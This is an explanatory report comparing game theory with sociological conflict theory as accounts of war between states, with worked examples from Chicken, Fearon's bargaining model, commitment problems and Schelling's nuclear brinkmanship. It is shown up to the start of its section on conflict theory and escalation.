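# Game theory and conflict theory as models of conflict between states and other large actors

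## What the two frameworks are and what is compared

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Conflict theory is a body of work in sociology and conflict research that explains conflict by group interests, power, solidarity and escalation. Solidarity means members' attachment to their group and their readiness to make sacrifices for it. Escalation means that the sides use increasingly severe means, often in response to each other. Scholars have applied both frameworks to conflicts between large actors, meaning states, alliances, armed movements and big firms. Each of these consists of many people but can act in its own name.

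The two frameworks lead to different questions about the same dispute. Suppose two governments claim the same island. A game theorist asks what each government can do, how much it values each possible result, and what it believes about the other. A conflict theorist is more likely to ask how people on either side came to care about the island, which factions gained from the quarrel, and why each act of retaliation made another one easier to order. Critics often complain that the game theorist asks too few questions for a real conflict between states. They may be right, but it is hard to tell without knowing what goes into a game and what people want a model for.

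### What a game contains

The encyclopedia entry *Game Theory* defines a game as an abstract description of a situation in which the outcome depends on the choices of everyone involved. The description has to specify four things.

The players are the decision-makers. In models of war they are usually states, and the modeller usually treats each state as a unitary actor, meaning one decision-maker with one set of preferences, even though a real state includes a cabinet, an army and an electorate. A strategy is a player's plan of action, which in the simplest games is a single choice. A payoff is a number that shows how highly a player ranks an outcome. Payoffs need not represent money or territory. For example, a government may rank backing down in public below losing a province. Information is what each player knows when it chooses. Private information is what one side knows about its own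 strength or resolve but the other does not, and it matters a great deal in game theorists' explanations of why wars happen.

The game of Chicken is a standard example. Two states confront each other, and each can yield or stand firm. They choose at the same moment, and each knows the other's payoffs. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | State B yields | State B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
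| **State A yields** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **State A stands firm** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If B yields, A gets 4 by standing firm and 3 by yielding, so it does better to stand firm. If B stands firm, A gets 2 by yielding and 1 by standing firm, so it does better to yield. The same holds for B. Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Chicken has two "pure" equilibria, in which each side makes a definite choice. In one, A stands firm and B yields, and in the other, B stands firm and A yields. Mutual yielding is not an equilibrium, because either side could get 4 instead of 3 by standing firm.

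There is also a "mixed" equilibrium, in which each state chooses at random. Let *p* be the probability that B stands firm. A's expected payoff is 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 3 − *p* from yielding and 4(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 4 − 3*p* from standing firm. A is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which happens at *p* = 1/2. The same calculation for B shows that A must also stand firm half the time, so both stand firm a quarter of the time. Each state's expected payoff is 2.5, which is worse than the 3 each would get if both yielded.

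This last result depends heavily on the exact payoffs. *Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis* (Brams, 2001) gives the same four pairs of payoffs for the confrontation of October 1962, but only as ranks, from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst. Ranks are enough to find the pure equilibria but not the mixed one, which depends on how much worse a collision is than the other outcomes. If a collision counts as −97 instead of 1, the ranking and the pure equilibria stay the same, but in the mixed equilibrium each side stands firm one time in a hundred, and they collide one time in ten thousand. A modeller who computes probabilities with nuclear war set at 1 is therefore making a very large assumption about how bad it would be, perhaps without noticing.

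A second, more basic limitation is that Chicken has three equilibria, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one will occur. Brams calls this a frequent problem in interpreting game-theoretic results. The outcome has to depend on something else, such as custom, reputation or the order of moves. Suppose A moves first and B sees the move. If A stands firm, B gets 2 by yielding and 1 by standing firm, so B yields. A now wins, although the payoffs are unchanged. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1960) similarly observed that a driver at a crossing can force another to give way by visibly losing the ability to yield.

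In Brams's table for 1962, the United States chooses between a naval blockade of Cuba and an air strike, and the Soviet Union chooses between withdrawing its missiles and keeping them. The actual outcome was close to the compromise cell, since the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles and President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. Brams concluded that Chicken was a poor model of the crisis because that cell is not an equilibrium of Chicken. The two sides did not choose simultaneously, because the Soviet leaders were responding to a blockade already in place. The American leaders also seem to have ranked the outcomes differently than Chicken assumes. Robert Kennedy feared that a sudden attack would look like Pearl Harbor in reverse, so Brams ranked an air strike during a Soviet withdrawal as America's second-worst outcome instead of its best. With that and his other changes to the American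 ranking, the game has no pure equilibrium, because in every cell one side or the other has a reason to change its choice.

*We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) instead keeps Chicken but makes it dynamic, so that both sides act over the course of the crisis. It is the third game model of the same thirteen days, and the three differ in structure and implications. Game theory is better understood as a language for writing models of conflict than as a single theory of it, and an objection that refutes one model may not apply to another.

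### What "conflict theory" means

The name has three current uses, and they are easy to confuse because Karl Marx turns up in more than one of them.

The oldest form of conflict theory belongs to sociology. In *The Basics of Conflict Theory*, Collins (1974) traced the tradition from Machiavelli and Hobbes to Marx and Max Weber, and located its starting point in a cynical realism about human society. Marx derived conflicting interests from the division between people who own property and people who don't. Weber added struggles over power and status. Georg Simmel wrote about conflict as a subject in its own right, and American sociologists could read his *The Sociology of Conflict* in English from 1904. In the 1950s, Lewis Coser took up Simmel's ideas about how conflict affects the groups involved, while Ralf Dahrendorf argued that the basic division is between people who give orders and people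 who take them. Both wrote when functionalism, the dominant school in sociology, tended to treat stable societies as harmonious and conflict as an aberration.

Randall Collins later summarised the result in the encyclopedia article *Conflict Theory*, writing that actors pursue their interests against others and that how they fare depends on their resources for organising. He also claims that conflicting interests stay latent until a group mobilises, which it can do only if its members live or work close together, can pay for ways to communicate, and share a culture. This claim is especially relevant to a comparison with game theory, because game theorists list the players before the analysis begins, whereas sociologists in this tradition also try to explain why a player exists.

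The name also covers the conflict research that grew up after the Second World War, which dealt more with war than with class. Its early figures included Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who wrote equations for arms races; the economist Kenneth Boulding; and the mathematical biologist Anatol Rapoport. The sociologist Louis Kriesberg came later. Neu and Kriesberg (2019), in *Conflict Analysis and Resolution*, describe an interdisciplinary field concerned with how people can deal with conflicts constructively, from the family to the state. The field tends to define conflict more broadly than game theorists do. Bartos and Wehr (2002), in *Understanding Conflict*, hold that conflict can come from incompatible goals, hostility, or both. A game theorist can include hostility in the payoffs by letting a player value the other's loss, but must then decide in advance how strong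 the hostility is.

In this report, "conflict theory" means the sociological tradition and post-war conflict research. Some readers may know the term in a different sense from *Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018), a post by Scott Alexander on the blog Slate Star Codex that contrasts two attitudes to politics. Mistake theorists see the state as a patient and political opponents as fellow doctors who disagree about the diagnosis. Conflict theorists see politics as a war between blocs with opposed interests, in which debate settles little. LessWrong, an online forum, gives Jeremy Bentham as an example of the first attitude and Marx as an example of the second. *Conflict vs. mistake in non-zero-sum games* (2020), a post by Nisan on the same forum, translates the contrast into game theory using the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which neither player can gain unless the other loses. Nisan called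 it mistake theory when negotiators try to reach the frontier first and divide the gains later, and conflict theory when they insist on agreeing the division first. A reviewer, abramdemski, found this ordering confusing and suggested that the real difference is how much weight people give to enlarging the joint gain and how much to dividing it. Someone who believes that most feasible outcomes already lie near the frontier will think mainly about how to divide the gain. Both concerns arise in Chicken, because both states gain by avoiding a collision, but among the other three outcomes one state can do better only if the other does worse. Game theory can therefore already express Alexander's distinction, which gives no reason to choose between game theory and sociology.

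Alexander returned to the subject in 2025 with *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist*, on Astral Codex Ten, which argues against the belief that political disagreements come from material interests. The main theoretical argument is about free riders. A rich person who would save $50,000 from a tax cut has almost no selfish reason to campaign for it, because one more campaigner among a million hardly changes the odds. Alexander also estimates that a 2017 cap on a US tax deduction cost well-paid professionals in high-tax states about 5 per cent of their salaries, and says they made little fuss about it. Alexander's own explanation is that people back the positions that let them feel good about themselves and their group, and that insults between groups then provoke more insults. This is a fairly strong criticism of crude materialism, though one tax change is thin evidence about politics in general.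 It is a much weaker criticism of the sociologists, who do not assume that a shared interest is enough to make people act and therefore write a lot about mobilisation and solidarity. Alexander's account of insult and counter-insult is also rather close to what they call escalation.

### A shared history

The two frameworks were closer in their early years than their later separation suggests. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded game theory in 1944 with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Its most complete results concerned two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Schelling complained in 1960 that the theory had rarely been applied to problems such as deterrence. He argued that most international conflicts are not zero-sum, since both sides usually have something to gain from avoiding the worst outcome, and that interests would be completely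 opposed only in a war of extermination.

In a 1980 preface, Schelling recalled a visit from John Strachey, who had been a leading Marxist economist in the 1930s and later a British defence minister. Strachey had known that enemies could have common interests, but he had assumed that one could separate those interests from the conflict. Until he read the book, it had not occurred to him that the two could be aspects of a single structure.

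Many of the people who wanted a broader theory met at a research centre in Stanford, California, in 1954–55, where Boulding, Rapoport and the social psychologist Herbert Kelman were all fellows. Neu and Kriesberg treat that year as a catalyst for the field. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* followed at the University of Michigan in 1957, and a research centre there in 1959. The journal's early issues, as listed on EconPapers, included a mix of approaches. Schelling wrote on bargaining and limited war in the first issue, and Rapoport's essay on Richardson's mathematics of war filled most of the third. In 1958, Dahrendorf's "Toward a theory of social conflict" appeared in one issue, and Schelling's sixty-page proposal for reorienting game theory filled the next. In Oslo, the sociologist Johan Galtung founded the *Journal of Peace Research* in 1964.

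*The Making of a "Science of War and Peace"* (Tomas Rangil, 2006) reports that Boulding refereed Schelling's first essay on bargaining and praised it so warmly that the editor printed it almost unchanged. A conversation with Boulding in New Haven then helped Schelling formulate the idea of a focal point, a solution that stands out enough for each side to expect the other to settle on it. Focal points are one answer to the question the Chicken table leaves open. Boulding, Rapoport and Schelling all thought game theory in its original form had too little psychology and sociology to describe how people behave in conflicts. But they differed over the military. Schelling told the Michigan group in 1959 that he might not fully share its spirit, because he thought a sophisticated military policy could serve peace and deserved study.

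In *The Elements of Conflict*, Galtung judged that the two frameworks differ little in substance and can essentially be translated into each other. Both have actors and goals. Game theorists usually work with two actors, reduce all their goals to a single scale of utility, and concentrate on the choice of actions. Conflict theorists keep the goals separate and map which combinations are acceptable to everyone and which are possible. Galtung recommended using whichever framework suits the available information.

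That seems right for a snapshot of a conflict, but less clearly so for a conflict that runs for years. In an ordinary game, the modeller fixes the players and payoffs before play starts, whereas many of the conflict theorists' most interesting claims are about how fighting changes the groups and what they want. Game theorists can write models in which payoffs shift with events, but they have to supply a rule for how the payoffs shift, and conflict theorists claim to know something about that rule.

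### Explanation, prediction and advice

Schelling gave three reasons to study conflict as strategy: we may want to win, to understand how the participants actually behave, or to influence what others do. Winning and influencing both call for advice, while understanding behaviour includes explaining conflicts and predicting them. Models from either framework can therefore be tested on advice, explanation and prediction, and a model can pass one of these tests and fail another.

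A model explains a conflict if it shows why events took the course they did and the historical record supports it. A modeller who already knows the outcome can choose payoffs to fit it. Brams guarded against this, at least partly, by looking for support for the American rankings in what the Kennedys said and wrote. Conflict theorists run a similar risk, because after any war it is easy to find earlier hostility and assume it was the cause. Schelling accepted that a theory built on rational calculation might be either a good approximation of real behaviour or a caricature, and thought that only later judgement could decide which.

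Prediction is a stricter test. The forecaster has to name an outcome, or a probability, before anyone knows the result, and has to do better than a simple alternative such as informed guesswork or the historical average. Chicken on its own fails this test because it allows either side to win and also allows a collision. The claim that retaliation breeds retaliation does not do much better on its own. It may describe many wars correctly, but it gives no date or threshold for escalation, and most border incidents do not become wars.

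Advice is good if the party that follows it ends up better off than it would have otherwise. Good advice does not require an accurate forecast. A government can benefit from using a model to learn which of its threats nobody will believe, even if it cannot foresee how the crisis will end. A good explanation can also lead to bad advice. The game of Chicken explains fairly well why a state might give up its ability to back down in a crisis, and it implies that a state should commit first and make sure the other side sees it. This advice is sound if only one government follows it, but if both commit at the same moment, neither can back down and they end up in the conflict both wanted to avoid.

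## The case for game theory as an account of war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) stated the puzzle that many game theorists of war have worked on since, which is why wars recur even though they are destructive. Both governments know beforehand that a war will kill people and destroy property. If it ends with one side holding 60 per cent of a disputed province, both would have done better to agree on that division at the start and avoid the losses. Even a winner that gained a great deal could have had the same gain without fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to identify what prevented such an agreement.

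Several familiar explanations of war don't show why states fight instead of settling. The theorist Kenneth Waltz wrote that war occurs "because there is nothing to prevent it", meaning that no world government exists to punish states for using force. Fearon accepts that this matters, but the absence of a world government only explains why states are free to fight, and they are equally free to settle. The common view that governments go to war when they expect to gain more than they lose has the same gap, since a settlement could give both sides more than war does.

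Fearon treated each state as a rational unitary actor to find out what could still cause a war between such states. He therefore set aside the explanations that leaders are irrational and that they enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the burdens, though he thought both important in practice. He found essentially two possibilities. Either the sides have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or they face a commitment problem, in which a deal both would like fails because one of them will later have reason to break it.

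### The bargaining range

States A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each. Let *p* be the probability that A wins a war, and suppose the winner takes the whole territory. War costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*, both as fractions of the territory's value. A's expected payoff from war is then *p* − *a*, and B's is 1 − *p* − *b*.

Suppose instead that the two sides agree to give A a share *x* and B the rest. A prefers this to war if *x* is greater than *p* − *a*. B prefers it if 1 − *x* is greater than 1 − *p* − *b*, which means *x* is less than *p* + *b*. Both sides therefore prefer any *x* between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* to war. This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, the total cost of the war, so such a deal exists whenever war costs something.

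For example, suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning, and war would cost A 0.1 and B 0.15. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B. These add up to 0.75 because the two sides would lose a combined 0.25 by fighting. The bargaining range for A's share runs from 0.5 to 0.75. If they agree on 0.6 for A, each side is better off than in a war by the cost it avoids.

The costs in this model are relative to the stakes. As Fearon notes, a government that cares a great deal about the territory has a low *a* or *b* even if it expects heavy casualties, while two governments with little to gain from each other have high values. The result also assumes that neither side values fighting for its own sake. If B's leaders or voters would welcome A's suffering, *b* could be negative, and the range could disappear.

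Fearon lists three assumptions behind the result. First, the states know that there is some true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Second, they dislike gambling, so they would take half the territory for certain over an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon thinks few leaders have broken this assumption, with Hitler as a possible exception. Third, the sides can divide the territory, or whatever else is at stake, as finely as they like. The result is useful because these assumptions seem fairly mild. It makes peace the normal outcome between rational states, so every war needs a special explanation.

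### Private information

Now suppose that A knows its own cost (0.1) and its chance of winning (0.6) but not B's cost, *b*. A knows only that *b* lies between 0 and 0.4, with every value equally likely. A makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand, *x*. B then either accepts, keeping 1 − *x*, or fights.

B knows its own cost. War is worth 0.4 − *b* to it, so it fights if 0.4 − *b* is greater than 1 − *x*, which means if *b* is less than *x* − 0.6. For any demand between 0.6 and 1, the probability of war is therefore (*x* − 0.6)/0.4. Write *y* for *x* − 0.6, the amount by which A's demand exceeds the level that every possible B would accept. A gets 0.5 if there is a war and 0.6 + *y* if there isn't, so its expected payoff is

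0.5(*y*/0.4) + (0.6 + *y*)(1 − *y*/0.4) = 0.6 + 0.75*y* − 2.5*y*².

This is largest at *y* = 0.15, where its slope, 0.75 − 5*y*, is zero. A's best demand is 0.75, and the chance of war is 0.15/0.4, or 37.5 per cent.

A could have had certain peace by demanding 0.6. Demanding 0.75 raises its expected payoff only slightly, from 0.6 to about 0.656, and brings a more than one-in-three chance of war. Neither side is stupid or bloodthirsty, yet whenever war happens, there was a settlement that both would have preferred. If *b* is 0.1, for instance, A's demand of 0.75 is above the range of 0.5 to 0.7 that both sides would have preferred to fighting.

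The risk of war falls as A's own cost rises. If war costs A 0.2 instead of 0.1, its best demand is 0.7 and the chance of war is 25 per cent. If war costs A 0.4 or more, A makes a demand that B is certain to accept. Fearon proves more generally that the risk of war is positive whenever A's own cost is small enough.

The exact figure should not be taken too seriously, because it depends on the assumptions that possible costs are evenly spread and that A can make only one demand. In *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, Zagare and Slantchev describe work that relaxed the second assumption. Robert Powell let the two sides alternate offers with no deadline and found that the trade-off between better terms and a higher risk of war remained. Bahar Leventoglu and Ahmer Tarar later changed the structure slightly and found that this trade-off was no longer the only equilibrium, because a state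 could also use less risky, though still costly, ways to learn what kind of opponent it faced. Private information can therefore lead rational states to war, but how often it does depends on how they bargain.

States can also disagree about who would win. In Fearon's example, two players must divide $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for all of it. If each has an even chance, fighting is worth $30 to each, and many divisions would be better for both. If each is certain of winning, fighting is worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. But two rational governments with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so in a strictly rationalist account, the disagreement can only come from private information. A general who overrates the courage of their own soldiers, or analysts who draw different conclusions from the same complicated evidence, may well cause a war, but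 they do so because they are less than fully rational.

### Why talk is not enough

A cannot solve this problem by asking B how much it minds fighting, because B has a reason to claim a low cost whatever its true cost is. Suppose that A believed B when it claimed a cost of only 0.05, and reduced its demand from 0.75 to 0.65. A B with a true cost of 0.3 would have accepted 0.75, so it would make the same claim and gain 0.1. A can work this out, so it learns nothing from the claim and still demands 0.75. Fearon proves that in this game, unless A picks its demand at random, costless talk changes neither the demand nor the risk of war.

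The crisis of July 1914 contains several examples. Russian leaders told Germany that they would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. They meant it, but the German foreign secretary, Jagow, had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he hid how strongly it backed Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Fearon suggests that as a result the British foreign secretary, Grey, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was already harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

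In 1904 the private information was about military strength. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew better than any European power how much its own army had improved. It was willing to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, and might have got better terms by sharing what it knew. But Russia would have had no reason to believe an unsupported claim of Japanese strength, and Japan could not have made a convincing one without revealing its plan of attack.

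These cases fit the theory quite well. Fearon also reports evidence against one part of it. If private information about strength often mattered, a rational government would take an opponent's refusal to back down as a sign of unexpected strength and lower its estimate of its own chance of winning. He knew of no clear instance of this in any international crisis, although leaders very often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. He accepts that ordinary limits of reasoning may explain disagreements about strength better than private information does.

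### Costly signals

B can signal more convincingly than by talking if it does something that a bluffing state would be unwilling to do. Fearon mentions building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, stationing soldiers abroad, and making public promises that would be embarrassing to break. In a 1997 article that Zagare and Slantchev summarise, Fearon divided such signals into two kinds. A government sinks costs when it takes on a loss that it bears whatever happens next, and it ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a loss only if it fails to carry out its threat.

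The example can also illustrate tying hands. Suppose B's cost of war is 0.2, so that war is worth 0.2 to it. B would accept a demand of 0.75, because that leaves it 0.25. Now suppose its leaders first promise the public that they will keep at least 0.3 of the territory, and would lose the equivalent of 0.1 in political standing by settling for less. Accepting 0.75 is then worth only 0.15, so B would rather fight. If A understands this, it does best to demand 0.7, and B gains 0.05 without a war. If B's cost were 0.38, the same promise would be riskier. War would be worth only 0.02 to B, so if A still insisted on 0.75, B would give in and lose the 0.1 in political standing. That risk discourages bluffing and makes the promise somewhat informative.

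The signal also creates a danger for both sides. A demand of 0.75 would have led to a settlement with a B whose cost is 0.2 before the promise, but it leads to war afterwards. If A makes that demand because it missed the promise or thought it was for show, B's attempt to communicate has caused the war. Fearon concludes that costly signals do not in general remove the risk of war by miscalculation and may even increase it.

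Later modellers have argued about how bad this trade-off is. Zagare and Slantchev describe a 2005 model by Slantchev in which a military build-up costs money whether or not war follows and improves the state's prospects in a war, so strong states can get better terms without running a higher risk. They also report doubts about public promises, since it isn't obvious why voters would punish a leader for a bluff that failed. The advice for governments is therefore less settled than the basic point that an opponent will discount any statement a government loses nothing by making.

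### Commitment problems

Private information explains how wars start better than it explains why they last. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell points out that after some years of fighting, each side usually knows a good deal about the other's strength and determination. Yet of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten.

Powell also thinks the usual informational models give an odd account of 1939. In these models, a state that knew exactly what its rival wanted would always concede it, since it would lose less by conceding than by fighting. But Britain became more willing to fight as it grew surer of Hitler's aims. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Powell concludes that Britain and Germany would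 probably have fought at some point even with full information, though he admits that this judgement is counterfactual.

A commitment problem can cause such a war. Suppose the territory yields benefits worth 1 in each of two periods. A is growing stronger, and would win a war with probability 0.3 in the first period and 0.9 in the second. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner of a war in the first period holds the territory for both periods. Both sides value the two periods equally, and both know all of this.

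If B fights at once, it wins with probability 0.7 and expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If B waits, A can offer it at most the entire territory today, worth 1. In the second period A could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, so it will not settle for less, and B can get at most 0.2. B's total from peace is therefore at most 1.2, and it falls to 1 if A takes the entire territory in the second period. Either way, B prefers war now, even if A offers it the entire territory today.

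Both sides would do better than war if A took 0.3 and B took 0.7 in each period. A would get 0.6 in total instead of the 0.5 it expects from a war now, and B would get 1.4 instead of 1.3. But B attacks because it knows that A cannot commit to accepting 0.3 in the second period, when A could get 0.8 by fighting.

Powell gives a general condition for this kind of failure. War follows when the rising state's power grows by more than the surplus that peace would save. In the example, A can secure 0.5 by fighting in the first period (counting both periods) and 0.8 by fighting in the second. The difference is 0.3, while the surplus is only the 0.2 that the two sides together would lose by fighting. If A's chance of winning had risen only to 0.7, A would have had to insist on just 0.6 in the second period. It could have let B have everything in the first period and 0.4 in the second, a total of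 1.4, and B would have had no reason to attack. Large, rapid changes in power are dangerous because they don't leave the sides time to adjust the terms, as small or gradual changes do.

Fearon emphasises that B, the declining state, attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, not because it expects A to attack later. German leaders in 1914 had this fear about Russia, whose growing power would have let it press harder in the Balkans and perhaps destabilise Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, but he doesn't claim that it alone produced the First World War, since Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

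The model also implies that a rising state may gain by giving away part of its future strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" as an example. A state that acquired territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains, which reduced their reason to attack it.

### First strikes, strategic land and indivisible goods

An advantage to striking first can create the same problem without any long-term rise or decline. In the earlier case, A's cost is 0.1 and B's is 0.15. If A's chance of winning is 0.75 when it attacks first and 0.45 when B does, A will attack unless it gets at least 0.65, and B will attack unless A's share is at most 0.6. No share satisfies both conditions, so no agreement is safe, although many would be better for both than a war. Fearon compares the two states to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but cannot trust each other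 not to shoot in the back. He doubts that this extreme case is common. In July 1914 many leaders thought it important to strike first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. A smaller first-strike advantage still narrows the range of safe agreements and makes other problems harder to solve.

Land can itself be a source of military power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they believed he would use the new position to demand more, and the Winter War followed. In a model of Fearon's that Powell describes, the weaker side gives up land step by step and never fights if each small piece changes the odds of victory only slightly. War requires a jump in the odds, which a mountain pass or a river line might bring. Powell adds that a small jump isn't enough to cause war if war destroys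 a fixed share of the prize and the side being asked to concede holds most of the bargaining power.

Some disputes are over things that seem impossible to divide, such as a throne claimed by two dynasties or a holy place that two religious communities may refuse to share. Fearon allowed that an indivisible prize could in principle cause a war between rational states, but he thought this rare, because states can usually pay each other or link the dispute to another one. Powell argues that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war, because war is itself a lottery and the sides could draw lots with the same odds instead of fighting. With the original 0.6 chance of victory for A, and costs of 0.1 for A and 0.15 for B, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B. Drawing lots would avoid those costs and be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B.

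If B loses the draw, it has nothing, whereas a war would still be worth 0.25 to it, so it has good reason to reject the result and fight. A would do the same if it lost. Powell compares this with two firms in a contract dispute, which can save the cost of a trial through arbitration only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards. The argument seems sound within its limits, and it changes the advice to mediators, who should look for ways to make the loser accept the result and need not look for a way to divide the prize. It doesn't explain why people come to regard a place as indivisible or would find a lottery over it insulting. Powell cites scholars who have studied how disputes harden in this way, and their work is closer to conflict theory.

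Powell adds two extensions that cover more of what real governments consider. One is the cost of staying armed. Most models of war include a cost for fighting but none for deterrence. If armies also cost money in peacetime, a state may go to war to end the expense. President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

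The second extension drops the assumption that each state is a unitary actor. Suppose that the faction governing A takes 80 per cent of whatever A has, and its domestic rival gets 20 per cent. The ruling faction has an even chance of staying in office if there is peace and a 90 per cent chance if A fights and wins. A's chance of winning is 0.6, and war destroys a tenth of the territory's value. The ruling faction can then expect about 0.4 of the territory's original value from war. Since it expects only half of whatever share A gets in a settlement, it would prefer peace only if A's share were above about 0.8, and B will concede no more than 0.64. The two states therefore go to war, although they would have settled as unitary actors. The rival faction could in principle secure peace by promising the rulers a larger share if they lost office, but the rulers would have no reason to believe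 the promise.

### Threats that leave something to chance

If two states can destroy each other with nuclear weapons, neither can credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose over a limited dispute, because carrying out the threat would be worse than giving way. Yet nuclear states do threaten each other, and sometimes one of them backs down. Schelling argued in his chapter "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance" that a state that cannot credibly threaten certain disaster can still threaten to create a risk of one.

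He later illustrated the idea with a scene that History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells. Two climbers roped together near the edge of a crevasse are arguing furiously. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But either can step closer to the edge, where the footing is poor, and the other must then decide how much danger the argument is worth.

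The payoffs from the game of Chicken can illustrate such a contest. Suppose a state values getting its way at 4, backing down at 2 and a nuclear war at −97. If it stands firm for one more round, accidental war follows with probability *q*, and otherwise its opponent gives in. Standing firm is then worth 4(1 − *q*) − 97*q*, or 4 − 101*q*, which is better than backing down as long as *q* is below about 2 per cent. An opponent that cares less about the dispute, and values winning at only 3, will accept a risk of no more than 1 per cent. A step that carries a 1.5 per cent risk will therefore make the opponent back down, although neither side would choose war deliberately.

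This explains how a state with weaker forces might win a crisis because it cares more about the outcome. As advice it is alarming, because 46 crises that each carry a 1.5 per cent risk of nuclear war together create a better than even chance of at least one such war, even though the risk may seem acceptable in any single crisis.

Zagare and Slantchev describe how Powell turned the idea into a formal model in the 1980s. In the model, each escalation creates a risk of all-out war that neither side controls, and Powell showed that under some conditions neither side will challenge the status quo. Many readers thought this explained why the superpowers had not fought, but Powell said it did not really solve the problem of credibility, because in his model chance, and not a player, carries out the threat that no rational player would carry out. He added that this weakness was already in Schelling's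 original idea and that the model had only exposed it. Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour have since proposed a rival theory in which only the players can carry out threats and some of them may prefer to do so.

### What simple models are good for

Defenders of these models accept that they are all very simple. Slantchev (2017), in *On the Proper Use of Game-Theoretic Models in Conflict Studies*, lists the simplifications in Fearon's model: there are only two actors and one issue, one side makes a demand and the other only answers, any deal takes effect without cost, war is a lottery that one side wins outright, and nothing further happens between the sides once it begins. He thinks these simplifications make the model good. A topographical map of Manhattan is far more accurate than a subway map, which distorts distances and routes, but the subway map is more useful to a visitor taking the train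 to a museum. Fearon's model is meant only to show that war is a wasteful way of dividing something and therefore needs explaining, and an extra actor or a second issue would make that harder to see.

A simple model also makes it easier to find out which assumption produces a result. In 2007, Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay proved that rational states could not go to war merely because both were optimistic about winning. The mathematics was correct, but Slantchev recounts that many specialists found the conclusion hard to believe, and that a referee rejected another scholar's paper because of it. Slantchev and Tarar eventually traced the result to the assumptions that either side could prevent war just by choosing to negotiate and that the terms of peace did not depend on what the sides did. Under these assumptions, Iraq could have ended its war with the Islamic State by ceasing fire and leaving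 the group with nothing. Fey and Ramsay were not persuaded, but the two pairs of authors know exactly what they disagree about, which would be difficult to achieve with a verbal theory of optimism and war.

Models can also clarify an old debate about whether war is least likely when states are evenly matched or when one is much stronger. Zagare and Slantchev report an analysis by Powell suggesting that the risk of war depends instead on how far the distribution of power differs from the existing distribution of benefits. The bargaining range shows why. Suppose that war costs A 0.1. If A has an even chance of winning but holds only 0.2 of the territory, it expects 0.4 from war and will demand changes. If A has a 0.9 chance of winning but already holds 0.85, it expects only 0.8 from war and has nothing to gain by fighting. This would explain why statistical studies had found no consistent relation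 between the balance of power and war, although Zagare and Slantchev say that nobody has yet tested the idea fully.

Slantchev does not claim that any of this makes game theory rigorous. The analysis follows strict rules, but scholars have to argue about which assumptions to make and what the symbols mean. He illustrates this with a model in which bank presidents set fire to their trousers. If a president whose bank is sound finds this less costly than one whose bank is failing, the fire is a costly signal and customers should trust the bank. Relabelling the fire as opening the books to an audit makes the ridiculous model sensible without changing the mathematics. Critics often say that game theory can explain anything. Slantchev replies that bad modellers do assume what they want to prove, but that readers can usually spot the odd assumption responsible.

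He goes further and objects to judging models by their empirical performance at all, ending his lecture with a plea to "lay off" such demands. This protects the models from failed tests, but it also leaves no grounds for trusting them as forecasts. They can still help to explain a war by suggesting what to look for. Fearon is more modest. He concedes that private information and the absence of a world government are always present, so they cannot by themselves explain why one crisis ends in war and another does not. Erik Gartzke later developed this point into an argument about the limits of prediction. To explain why crises end differently, a modeller has to measure things that vary, such as the speed of a power shift or the cost of fighting.

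Zagare and Slantchev acknowledge several limits of the method besides the multiple equilibria that Chicken illustrates. Some results depend on what a player would believe after seeing a move that was never supposed to happen. Models with many players who all have secrets quickly become impossible to solve, which is a serious drawback for a subject that includes alliances and world wars.

Slantchev also argues that simple models may be more realistic than complicated ones. He doubts that government leaders weigh dozens of variables or follow long chains of strategic reasoning. If they rely on shortcuts, a more complicated model could be further from how they think. This is plausible, but it supports simplicity in general, not the particular simplifications in the bargaining model. A leader who thinks mainly about avenging the last attack also has a simple view of the conflict, and *p*, *a*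 and *b* may not describe it well.

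## The case for conflict theory as an account of escalation

The bargaining model takes as given the two sides, their aims and what each would lose by fighting. Conflict theorists try to explain how scattered people become a party to a conflict, why they want what they want, and how much they will bear to get it. They also hold that fighting changes all three, usually for the worse at first.

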